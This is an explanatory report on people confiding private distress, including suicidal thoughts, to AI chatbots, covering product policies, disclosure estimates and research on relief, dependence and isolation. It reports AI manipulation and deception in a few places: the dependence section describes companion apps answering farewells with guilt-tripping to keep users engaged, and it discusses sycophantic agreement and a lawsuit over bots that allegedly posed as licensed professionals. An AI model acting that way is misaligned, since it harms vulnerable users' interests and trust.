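# AI systems as confidants, counsellors and secret keepers, and how current products respond to private distress

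## The roles a chatbot can play when someone confides in it

Most people use AI chatbots for work, study or looking things up, but many also tell them private things, such as that a marriage is failing, that they once hurt somebody, or that they think about suicide. People used to confide such things to a friend, a doctor or a priest, or keep them to themselves. Chatbots now receive a great many of these disclosures, mostly through products designed for other purposes.

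Users who type "I have not told anyone this, but I no longer want to be here" may want different things from a chatbot. Some want to be heard. A good reply to them takes the sentence seriously and leaves room for more, while a bare block of helpline numbers would probably end the conversation. Others want help to stop feeling this way. A good reply to them finds out how bad things are, including whether they have a passing wish to be dead or a plan for tonight, and responds accordingly. Others are most concerned that they have not told anyone before. A good reply to them starts by explaining truthfully who else can read the message and what would make those people act on it, because these users need to know that before they say more.

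### Confidant, counsellor, secret keeper

A confidant is someone a person tells private matters to in order to be heard, without expecting treatment. A counsellor agrees to help with a problem and is accountable for doing so competently. A secret keeper is both able and obliged to withhold from others what they have been told. A locked diary doesn't meet this definition because it has no duty to keep a secret, and neither does a friend who has sworn silence but leaves her phone where others can read it.

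Some people need a chatbot to play only one role. A widow who writes about her husband's last weeks wants a confidant. She has no problem for anyone to fix, and she would not mind if her sister read what she wrote. A man who gets panic attacks before meetings, and whose wife and manager both know about them, wants a counsellor, and he will judge the chatbot by whether the attacks become less frequent. A woman who is about to leave a violent husband asks an assistant to store the address of the flat she has rented. She wants a secret keeper, and she needs the account to be secure from her husband more than she needs sympathy.

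Human professionals usually combine these roles under known rules. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, points out that clinicians accept a duty of care and enforceable legal limits on when and how to act. A chatbot can seem to fill any of these roles without its maker having accepted any obligations. In Coast Reporter's *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries*, Ryan McBain, a policy researcher at RAND, called it a "gray zone" whether chatbots provide treatment, advice or companionship.

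People's reasons for confiding in a chatbot roughly match these roles. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used a chatbot for emotional support. The most common reason, which 62.4% chose, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. These people wanted a confidant whom their problems would not affect. About 31% could not afford professional support and 29% could not get it soon enough, which suggests that they lacked a counsellor. Another reason, chosen by 21.3%, was fear of what might happen if they told a professional. One of these respondents worried about being hospitalised because nobody else could look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. This person lacked someone who would listen without taking action.

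Only 34% of the sample wanted the AI to act like a therapist, but at least 70% of those at risk endorsed specific things therapists do, such as acknowledging what the person said and checking it against reality. Varadarajan and colleagues interpret this as people choosing parts of therapy while avoiding its procedures and reporting duties. In this report's terms, they want much of the counsellor's skill and the secret keeper's silence, which a human counsellor cannot always offer together.

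The same survey asked people to rank six possible replies to an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts. The favourite was to acknowledge the user and then show standard crisis resources. People disagreed about immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. Each person also received a preference score, calculated as the average rank of the three replies that keep engaging with the user minus the average rank of the three that offer resources or hand the user over. Since rank 1 is best, a positive score means a preference for resources or a handover, and the possible range is −3 to +3. People with no suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life) in the past year averaged +1.30, and people with any averaged +0.54. People with two or more markers of risk averaged +0.07, so the group nearest to danger had almost no preference either way on average. The message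 was hypothetical, and what people prefer may not be what keeps them safe, but the result counts against a single standard reply.

### What the makers built, and what they promise

General-purpose assistants are chatbots for many tasks, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their makers promise little to someone in distress. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* states that Claude is no substitute for professional advice or medical care, and the company's suicide and self-harm protocol says it does not intend Claude to diagnose or treat. Anthropic is also reserved about the role of confidant, writing in June 2025 that Claude "is not designed for emotional support and connection". OpenAI accepts a somewhat larger role for its chatbot. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says ChatGPT can offer "a supportive space for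 people to process what they're feeling" and guide them towards friends, family or a professional.

Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed for an ongoing personal relationship, so customers are more or less signing up for a confidant. Even so, it can be unclear whether a bot is acting as a confidant or a counsellor. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, alleging that some of its bots falsely presented themselves as licensed medical professionals (Axios, *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 2026).

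The maker of a therapy chatbot openly takes on the counsellor's job, and so has to show that the product works. Varadarajan and colleagues describe three. In a randomised trial with young adults, Woebot delivered material from cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on habits of thought. Wysa combines conversation with set exercises. Therabot, which was fine-tuned by experts and generates its replies freely, has also been tested in a randomised trial.

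Most confiding happens in products that were not built for it. Saltz and Leibowicz call general-purpose chatbots the default AI therapists for many people in crisis, because so many people already have one open. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes how a user arrives with a practical task, the conversation turns personal, and emotional support emerges as a by-product. Such a user has not chosen a counsellor or read what the maker promises about the chatbot's use as one.

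A chatbot can drift into acting as confidant, counsellor and secret keeper at once, as ChatGPT did for a 29-year-old American woman who died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her family found a log of nearly 1,800 pages in which she had confided in ChatGPT as it played a therapist named Harry. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her human therapist, her parents and her best friend had not known she was suicidal. ChatGPT was not marketed or regulated as health technology. It did recommend 988, the US crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it.

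### Kinds of disclosure

What someone discloses matters as much as the role they want filled, mainly because it changes who could still come to harm.

| Kind | Example | Who could still come to harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary distress | A student has failed a year and cannot face telling his parents | Usually nobody, at least not soon |
| Suicidal ideation or self-injury | A user no longer wants to be here | The user |
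| Past wrongdoing | A driver damaged a parked car years ago and left | Usually nobody new, though someone may be owed the truth |
| Continuing harm | A carer takes money from an old man's account every month | The person on the receiving end, who may be the user |
| Planned harm to others | A user intends to attack a former partner | Someone who probably does not know |

Suicidal ideation and self-injury share a row, but self-injury means hurting oneself deliberately without intending to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. Saltz and Leibowicz treat the two together because they frequently occur in the same people and because current AI systems have trouble distinguishing the intent behind them. Suicidal ideation ranges from a passive wish to be dead, through active thoughts of suicide, to planning and intent. People move along that range in both directions, sometimes within one conversation,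 so a reply that suits one message may not suit a later one.

Past wrongdoing differs from continuing harm in whether silence will hurt anyone from now on. If a listener keeps quiet about the old man's account, next month's theft can go ahead, whereas silence about the parked car adds no new harm. Planned harm puts the most pressure on a secret keeper, since a warning might still prevent it. With suicidal ideation, the person at risk is also the one asking for secrecy, which is why the confidant's and the counsellor's instincts differ so sharply there.

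### The model, the product and the policy

Several separate decisions shape what happens after a disclosure, and different teams make them. Saltz and Leibowicz sort these decisions into three layers.

At the model layer, developers train the system to produce some replies and avoid others. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers. On Claude.ai, it also gives Claude a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation.

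The product layer is everything the company puts around the model. On Claude.ai, a classifier (a small AI model that sorts messages) scans conversations, including fiction, for possible suicidal ideation. If it detects any, a banner shows ways to reach human support, drawn from a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. The product layer also includes memory, which determines whether a disclosure in one chat affects a later one. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes research into responding properly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another. Companies also decide whether to offer alerts. In 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a feature that can contact a person the user has named in advance, though setting it up could be difficult for someone in crisis, as Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard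 to find*.

The policy layer consists of company rules about human review and reporting. Anthropic has internal procedures for handling concerns about someone's safety that come from another user or an outsider rather than from its own detection. Saltz and Leibowicz quote OpenAI's rule as of August 2025, under which the company might refer a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy.

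A product can have some of these layers and lack others. Many apps run on a model that their makers license from a larger developer. Such an app inherits the trained behaviour but has no banner or review team unless its maker adds them. Within one product, detection can also work better than response. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported tests in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but much less reliable at pointing users to help.

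Whether a chatbot makes a decent confidant depends largely on how its developer trained the model, but whether it can keep a secret depends on company policy. A chatbot's promise of secrecy doesn't stop staff from reading the chat if company rules allow it. Users seem to care about this. Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rate seven qualities, and openness about the limits of privacy came second, behind honesty about uncertainty and limitations. Emotional warmth came last.

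### How many people disclose

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated on 27 October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025).

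A message such as "I no longer want to be here", with no sign of a plan, would probably count towards the 0.05% of messages, but its author might well not be counted in the 0.15% of users. So more people probably disclose suicidal thoughts of some kind than the headline figure suggests.

To get the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like, reviewed its definitions with outside experts, and estimated how often real traffic matched them. Because these conversations are so rare, small detection errors can distort the estimates. An example with invented error rates shows how. Suppose 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) actually show suicidal planning, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, for a raw count of 0.235%. If it wrongly flagged two in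 a thousand, the raw count would rise to about 0.33%. OpenAI itself warned that small differences in method can change the result a great deal. It called the number an initial estimate, gave no margin of error, and said that later measurements might not be comparable. Outsiders cannot repeat the count without access to the chats.

Ten months later, in August 2026, NPR applied the same percentage to 900 million users and got more than 1.35 million people a week. The number rose only because the user base had grown, and the percentage was measured before a year of changes to the models.

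For a newer study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automated classifier found that roughly 6% of these, about 38,000, came from people asking what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of that group, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The study gives no rate for suicidal disclosure, and because it counts only requests for guidance, it may miss users who only wanted to be heard. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* cites company reports that put emotional support at about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude.

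Surveys produce much larger numbers because they count people instead of conversations. Someone who confides in a chatbot once a month is counted in a survey, even if those conversations are a tiny share of the hundreds they have with it. NPR cites a survey in which 3 in 10 US adults use digital tools, including chatbots, for mental health.

The company reports have some independent support. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) covers 187,093 conversations donated by 766 people in the US, Britain and Canada. Mental health was the subject of 6,639 of them, or 3.5%, which is close to the companies' 3%. A small OpenAI model labelled the conversations, and nobody validated the labels clinically. People with the most to hide may also have declined to donate their chats. Each participant also filled in a standard depression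 questionnaire. Among those with at least moderate symptoms, 5.7% of conversations were about mental health, against 3.1% for the rest, and 2.2% were about loneliness or isolation, against 0.8%. They also had 14.2% of their conversations between eleven at night and five in the morning, against 9.7% for the rest, when few friends or counsellors are awake.

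## Whether confiding in a machine helps

People who confide in a chatbot at three in the morning presumably hope to feel better for it. The case for using one as a confidant is that many of them will, and it has four premises:

1. Telling a painful matter to a receptive listener relieves it.
2. Fear of judgement keeps many people from telling anybody.
3. People fear judgement less from a machine than from a person.
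4. A machine's replies are responsive enough for the relief to follow.

If all of these premises are true, someone who would otherwise have told no one is better off telling a machine. The argument doesn't apply to a man who types his worries into ChatGPT instead of ringing his brother.

### Whether telling brings relief

Talking about a painful experience tends to make people feel better for a while, but it may not help them get over it. In *Is Talking About an Emotional Experience Helpful?*, the psychologists Emmanuelle Zech and Bernard Rimé (2005) had some people talk about a very upsetting event and others about something trivial. Those who talked about the upsetting event said the conversation had done them good, but they remained about as upset by it as people who had not talked about theirs. The relief people get from a confidant is therefore best read as comfort.

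Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) found that talking about feelings in online chats brought short-term comfort. Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that they asked some people to talk about their feelings on a concern and others to go through their schedule for the day. *Replika in the Metaverse* gives the number of participants as 98. Those who had talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic and more understood afterwards.

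The researchers also told some participants that they were chatting with a person and others that they were chatting with a chatbot. A person typed every reply, because chatbots at the time could not answer emotional disclosures well. Participants benefited as much from the supposed chatbot as from the supposed person, and disclosed as much to it. But with 98 people spread over four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a fairly small difference. In her doctoral dissertation, Ho (2018) reports that disclosure behaviour and future well-being did vary with the partner's identity.

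### Fear of judgement

People confided in machines long before machines could understand them. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described his program ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a therapist who mostly repeats the patient's words. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* notes that ELIZA worked by simple rules of syntax and substitution. It looked for a keyword in the typed sentence, split the sentence around it, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put the pieces into a ready-made reply. Someone who typed that they needed some rest might be asked what getting some rest would mean to them.

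Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA, exchanged a few messages with it and then asked him to leave the room. This alarmed him, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers should not do some kinds of human work, including psychotherapy, even if they could.

The secretary was apparently comfortable telling the machine things but didn't want a person to see them. In 2014 Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested that difference in *It's Only a Computer*. They recruited 239 people for a health interview with an animated character on a screen. They told some participants that software ran the character, and others that a colleague in another room was watching, listening and choosing its lines. Regardless of what participants were told, software actually ran some of the interviews and a person ran the rest. About 150 participants remained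 after the researchers excluded spoiled sessions and people who misidentified who was in control.

Participants who thought software controlled the character scored 16.5 on a questionnaire about fear of being judged, against 18.6 for those who thought a person did. They also tried less hard to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Who was actually in control made no difference to either score. These questionnaire differences are not large, but the team's journal article of the same year also reported that people disclosed more when they thought the character was automatic. The study compared believing that nobody was listening with believing that a stranger was listening from another room, which is quite different from choosing between a chatbot and a friend.

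Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, tested the idea on people with more to lose by disclosing. They studied 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan, but dropped five because of technical failures. Each soldier answered three questions about post-traumatic stress on the official form, which goes on their military record, then on an anonymous computer form, and then in conversation with a virtual interviewer. They reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form. In a second, larger sample, a similar effect approached but did not reach statistical significance.

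Lucas and colleagues suggest that rapport with the interviewer led soldiers to report more symptoms in the interview than on the anonymous form, since the form also removed the risk to their careers. But in the first study, the interview came after the anonymous form and its questions were worded a little differently, which may explain some of the gap.

People who fear judgement less do not always disclose more. In *Digital Confessions* (2024), an experiment with 286 people, participants feared judgement less from a chatbot than from a human but trusted the human more. They described their disclosures to both as equally intimate. Guy Laban, of Ben-Gurion University, told PsyPost that in his earlier work people tended to disclose more to a human than to a robot or chatbot at a first meeting. In his newer experiment, with only 22 adults, participants disclosed more to a chatbot when the researchers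 introduced it as human.

The disagreement probably comes partly from differences in what people had to hide. Gratch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people disclosed more on computerised questionnaires than through traditional methods, especially when the information was illegal, unethical or stigmatised. People told to chat in a laboratory may have nothing of that sort to disclose.

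Anonymity may also matter more than whether the listener is a machine. In *Digital Confessions*, perceived anonymity was the only factor that directly affected how intimate the disclosures were. That anonymity may be imaginary for someone logged in under their own name, because users often have partial or mistaken ideas of how chatbots process their data (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*).

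The premise about fear of judgement is also too narrow. Respondents in Varadarajan and colleagues' study most often said they did not want to burden anyone. Confiding in a machine eases that worry rather better than it eases fear of judgement, because the machine won't worry afterwards about what it has heard.

### Whether the replies are good enough

According to the intimacy process model, an influential theory in relationship science summarised in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, people who disclose something feel closer to the listener when the reply makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. This effect depends on how the reply seems to the person who disclosed, so a machine could in principle produce it without having any inner life.

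Wording is no longer the obstacle it was for Ho in 2018. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of recent studies, reports that people rate AI-written language as more empathic than human-written language. Chatbots are weaker at attending to the particular person. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which AI replies scored higher on empathy than human peers' replies but asked fewer clarifying questions. In their own tests on posts about suicide and self-harm, the main fault in the models' unguided replies was inattention to what the person had written.

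A well-worded reply also loses some of its value when people believe it came from an AI. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, varied the label as Ho's team had, but used replies written by AI instead of by people. Across nine studies, they told 6,282 participants that replies to their own emotional situations came from either a person or an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions, when they thought a human had sent them. Replies labelled as human had less benefit when participants suspected that the sender had used AI.

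The penalty fell mainly on replies that stressed shared feeling and care. That makes sense, since "I feel for you" means less from something that may feel nothing, while a clear account of someone's problem is useful whoever wrote it. Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* notes that the interactions were brief, so the penalty might grow or shrink with longer use.

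Ho's team may have missed this penalty because their study was small, or because their participants got much of the benefit from talking, whereas the ratings in Rubin and colleagues' studies depended on the reply.

Confiding in an AI may help even if its words comfort people less than a person's would, as long as people who know they are talking to an AI feel better than they would have otherwise. The best evidence on this is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues. In one of their experiments, people spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 6.8 points with the AI and by 7.1 with the stranger. It fell by about 3 points with YouTube, which was not statistically significant, and rose by 4.9 among people who did nothing. Each group had between 37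 and 58 people.

The researchers told another group that the same software was a person before they chatted with it. Among the 32 who believed this, loneliness fell by 9.9 points. This is weak evidence of the same label penalty, because those 32 were a minority of the group and were lonelier to begin with.

In a week-long experiment, loneliness fell by about 6 points on average during each daily session with an AI companion. It also declined over the week, but just as much among people who only filled in a questionnaire. The benefit therefore looks momentary, and months of heavy use may have quite different effects.

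De Freitas and colleagues also compared three chatbots built on the same model: a caring companion, a businesslike assistant, and a bot that would only do sums, unit conversions and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not fall with the limited bot. Average scores for feeling heard were 71, 25 and 12 out of 100, and feeling heard accounted for more of the difference in loneliness than how competent the chatbot seemed. This is good evidence that the way a machine replies affects how much relief people get. But the participants were paid volunteers rather than people who had come with something painful to tell.

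### Accounts from people in crisis

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked 53 US adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis to write about one memorable occasion. They also interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates. Four respondents were actively suicidal, while for 40% the trigger was trouble in a relationship, such as a partner's infidelity or a family fight. One respondent's problem was with a boyfriend who was also their only support.

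A third of the respondents chose AI because they feared judgement, and 26% because they did not want to be a burden. One respondent had wanted "to speak to something that doesn't have to hold a burden". For 32%, the reason was that they could not reach a professional or a peer at the time, and some of them had a regular therapist. The most common use was venting, at 44%.

Of the users, 79% were somewhat or extremely satisfied with how it had gone. Afterwards, 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend or relative and 16% went to sleep. So nearly two in five turned to another person, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that chatbots only replace human contact. One user called the chatbot "a life-saving bridge" to the morning, when they could ring their therapist. Nobody rang a helpline, even where the chatbot kept recommending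 one, and one person found the repeated recommendation frustrating.

These accounts probably make chatbots look more helpful than they are. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a non-profit whose readers may be unusually willing to seek help, and the survey could not include anyone who had died after talking to a chatbot. Respondents described the conversations from memory, and there was no comparison group to show what they would have done without a chatbot.

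Relief can also do harm. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often seek reassurance compulsively, and in the interviews, an advocate who runs a support group for them warned that a chatbot can reinforce this compulsion. The advocate suggested that the chatbot might do better to tell them that it is all right not to know.

### Caring, trust and confiding in return

Even if the relief is real, one could object that the machine is not a confidant, because a confidant must be able to care about the speaker, be trusted, or confide in return.

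The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that a chatbot conversation does not give people the sense of being known by another person, because "there's nothing there". But the scores for feeling heard reported by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that many users do get something like that sense. Epley could answer that these users are mistaken, and that being known matters as well as feeling known.

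A friend who cares may also check on someone the day after hearing that they are desperate. Her listening is valuable partly because the person knows she gave up an evening to do it. A chatbot gives up nothing to listen, which appeals to people who hate to be a burden but also makes its attention a poor sign that they matter to anyone.

*Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, is the standard starting point on trust. It separates trust from mere reliance, such as people's reliance on alarm clocks, bridges and one another's habits. To trust someone, for Baier, is to leave oneself open to harm from them in the expectation that they bear one good will, so a failure of trust can amount to betrayal. Her example of mere reliance is Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who by legend set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed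 them.

By this standard, users can rely on Claude or Gemini to answer patiently at any hour, but they cannot properly trust it unless it is capable of good will. If an update made it curt, they would lose something useful, but the chatbot would not have betrayed them. The company's staff, however, can feel good or ill will towards users, and they decide who may read the chats, so anyone who confides in the chatbot is also trusting the company, even if they don't realise it.

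Some philosophers doubt that trust requires good will. In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley argues that to trust someone is to rely on them to meet a commitment. On this view the chatbot's feelings are irrelevant, but the user still depends on the company, and most makers of general-purpose assistants have committed to very little.

The demand that confiding be mutual comes from the philosophy of friendship. Laurence Thomas, in *Friendship* (1987), held that close friends build trust by telling each other private things. Each gives the other the means to hurt them, and because both do so, the exchange shows mutual special regard. A chatbot has no such secrets to share. It can write about its own loneliness, but this gives the user no power over it. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reports mixed results from experiments with chatbots that "confide". One such chatbot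 encouraged users to share deeper feelings over time, but in another study even deep disclosures by the chatbot failed to foster intimacy.

In *Friendship and the Self* (1998), Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett argued that friends are distinguished by letting each other shape them. Someone might take up birdwatching because a friend loves it, or start to see himself as stubborn because she teases him about it. Swapping secrets does not make a friendship, in their view, because people tell therapists things they would never tell a friend, and some close friends rarely confess anything.

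If Cocking and Kennett are right, a chatbot's lack of secrets doesn't matter much, but the chatbot still falls short as a friend. It can influence how users see themselves, and it will take up any interest they mention. It would do the same for anybody, though, so this isn't evidence of any regard for them.

Both theories are about friendship, but a confidant need not be a friend. A priest hearing confession says nothing about his own sins, and people sometimes tell a stranger on a train what they have never told their families. The lack of mutual disclosure counts against calling a chatbot a friend, but hardly counts against confiding in one. Baier's distinction is harder to dismiss, because even someone who confides in a stranger trusts the stranger not to use the information against them.

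### The comparison with a diary

Defenders of the AI confidant can reply that keeping a diary also brings relief, although a diary does not care, cannot betray anyone and never confides in return. There is reasonable evidence that writing helps. James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall (1986) had students write about either a traumatic experience or a trivial topic for 15 minutes on each of four consecutive nights. Those who wrote about both the facts of the trauma and their feelings felt worse straight afterwards, but made fewer visits to the student health centre over the following months. Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 experiments found that such writing has real but small benefits on average.

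This shows that relief does not require a listener who cares. But a diary is not a confidant, because nobody else reads it. If a chatbot helps only in the way a diary does, it is useful to write to, but its replies need some further justification.

Evidence is split on whether a chatbot's replies add anything to the act of confiding. De Freitas and colleagues found that self-disclosure and distraction alone do not explain their companion's effect, and their caring chatbot did far more good than the businesslike one. But in a randomised study of 296 first-semester students, a supportive AI "friend" did no better than a journal. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) says the students spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, chatting with the AI or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day, and only those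 who texted another student became less lonely. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% with the student and about 2% with the chatbot.

That study measured loneliness after two weeks, not the relief of telling somebody a secret, so a chatbot might still give more immediate relief than a diary. A kind reply may help the widow writing about her husband's last weeks to keep writing, even if she knows that no person has read her words. But a chatbot can misread a hint or encourage a bad idea, which a notebook can't. It can also leave people feeling that they have told someone, when the friends who might have helped still know nothing.

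## Dependence, isolation and a listener that agrees too readily

Critics of AI confidants often conflate three harms: emotional dependence, displacement of human contact, and sycophancy. A woman who talks to a companion app until two every morning and has tried and failed to stop is emotionally dependent on it, meaning that she relies on it for comfort in a way that she finds hard to reduce or that harms other parts of her life. A man who used to ring his brother on Sundays and now tells a chatbot about his week has let it displace human contact, even if he could easily stop using it. A student who complains about her flatmate may encounter sycophancy the first time she opens the app, if it tells her she did nothing wrong when she did. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

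Researchers need different evidence for dependence, displacement and sycophancy. Signs of dependence include failed attempts to cut down, distress when the chatbot is unavailable, and damage to sleep or work. Long hours alone don't show dependence, because people spend long hours on many things they could easily give up. Displacement means that chatbot use replaces time users would otherwise have spent with people, so the best test is to give a chatbot to some people at random and see whether they spend less time with others than the rest do. Researchers can measure sycophancy by comparing a model's verdicts with those of disinterested people, but they need a separate experiment to find out whether it harms anyone.

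These harms do not always occur together. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research on a group of companion-app users called "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but scored higher on problematic use.

### Dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Each person got one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation. Some received a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for. Others received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

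Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, socialised less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The link with dependence was the largest of the four. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may well have led some of them to chat more.

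The features the researchers did assign had small effects. With time of use held constant, people given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who talked freely, but less dependent on the chatbot. People who used either of the chatbot's voices were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though this advantage faded among heavy users. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly overall during the month, but there was no group without a chatbot for comparison, so the season could explain both changes. The average participant used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day, and dependence after the first week averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who confide in a chatbot for three hours a night.

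A newer and larger trial varied how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, which let them alter its internal activity. They found a direction in that activity associated with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. Adding that direction while the model wrote made its replies warmer, and subtracting it made them colder and more formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions ranging from cold to warm, and had them chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

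On 100-point scales, people who used relationship-seeking versions of the AI felt 6.0 points more sadness when conversations ended than people who used relationship-avoiding ones, and relied on the AI 2.7 points more. They also found it more engaging, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. So people's attachment grew while their enjoyment declined, which Kirk and colleagues compare with the early stages of other habits. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health.

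This is good causal evidence that a chatbot's manner can make people attached to it. It is weaker evidence of dependence, because people can be sad to lose something they can easily live without. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment, and the most intense ones put some people off.

The two trials' findings on confiding seem to conflict. Emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points in the British trial, whereas personal topics lowered dependence in the American one. This may be partly because Kirk and colleagues counted wanting to discuss problems with the AI, or acting on its advice, as reliance. Their comparison group talked about British policy, which gives people little reason to do either.

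Some companion apps also make it harder to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In about four out of ten, the bot responded with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly because they were curious or angry, and many became more inclined to quit the app. A long session may therefore show only that the app made leaving awkward.

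### Displacement of human contact

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included the comparison group that the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. In a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

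These results are evidence against the idea that any use of a companion app weakens friendships. But ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time for friends, and the participants were paid to chat rather than having sought out the app to meet a need.

The evidence on people who choose to use chatbots comes from surveys that follow the same users over time. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they tended to report more emotional isolation later, and when they felt more isolated, they tended to use chatbots more later. The link from chatbot use to later isolation rests on a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but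 chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At follow-up, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Each standard deviation of intensity of use went with about 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and each standard deviation less contact went with about 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives a very small difference in well-being, about 0.02 standard deviations.

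The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as that later chatbot use. People who turned to Character.AI because their friends had moved away during the year would produce the same pattern. The 63% who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed, although Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this.

They also found that people who used chatbots intensively at the start disclosed more to them a year later, but people who disclosed a lot at the start did not go on to use them more intensively. In this data, confiding looks more like a consequence of heavy use than a cause of it.

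### What the Gallup survey can't tell us

In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier. But about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI has not replaced friends for most of this age group.

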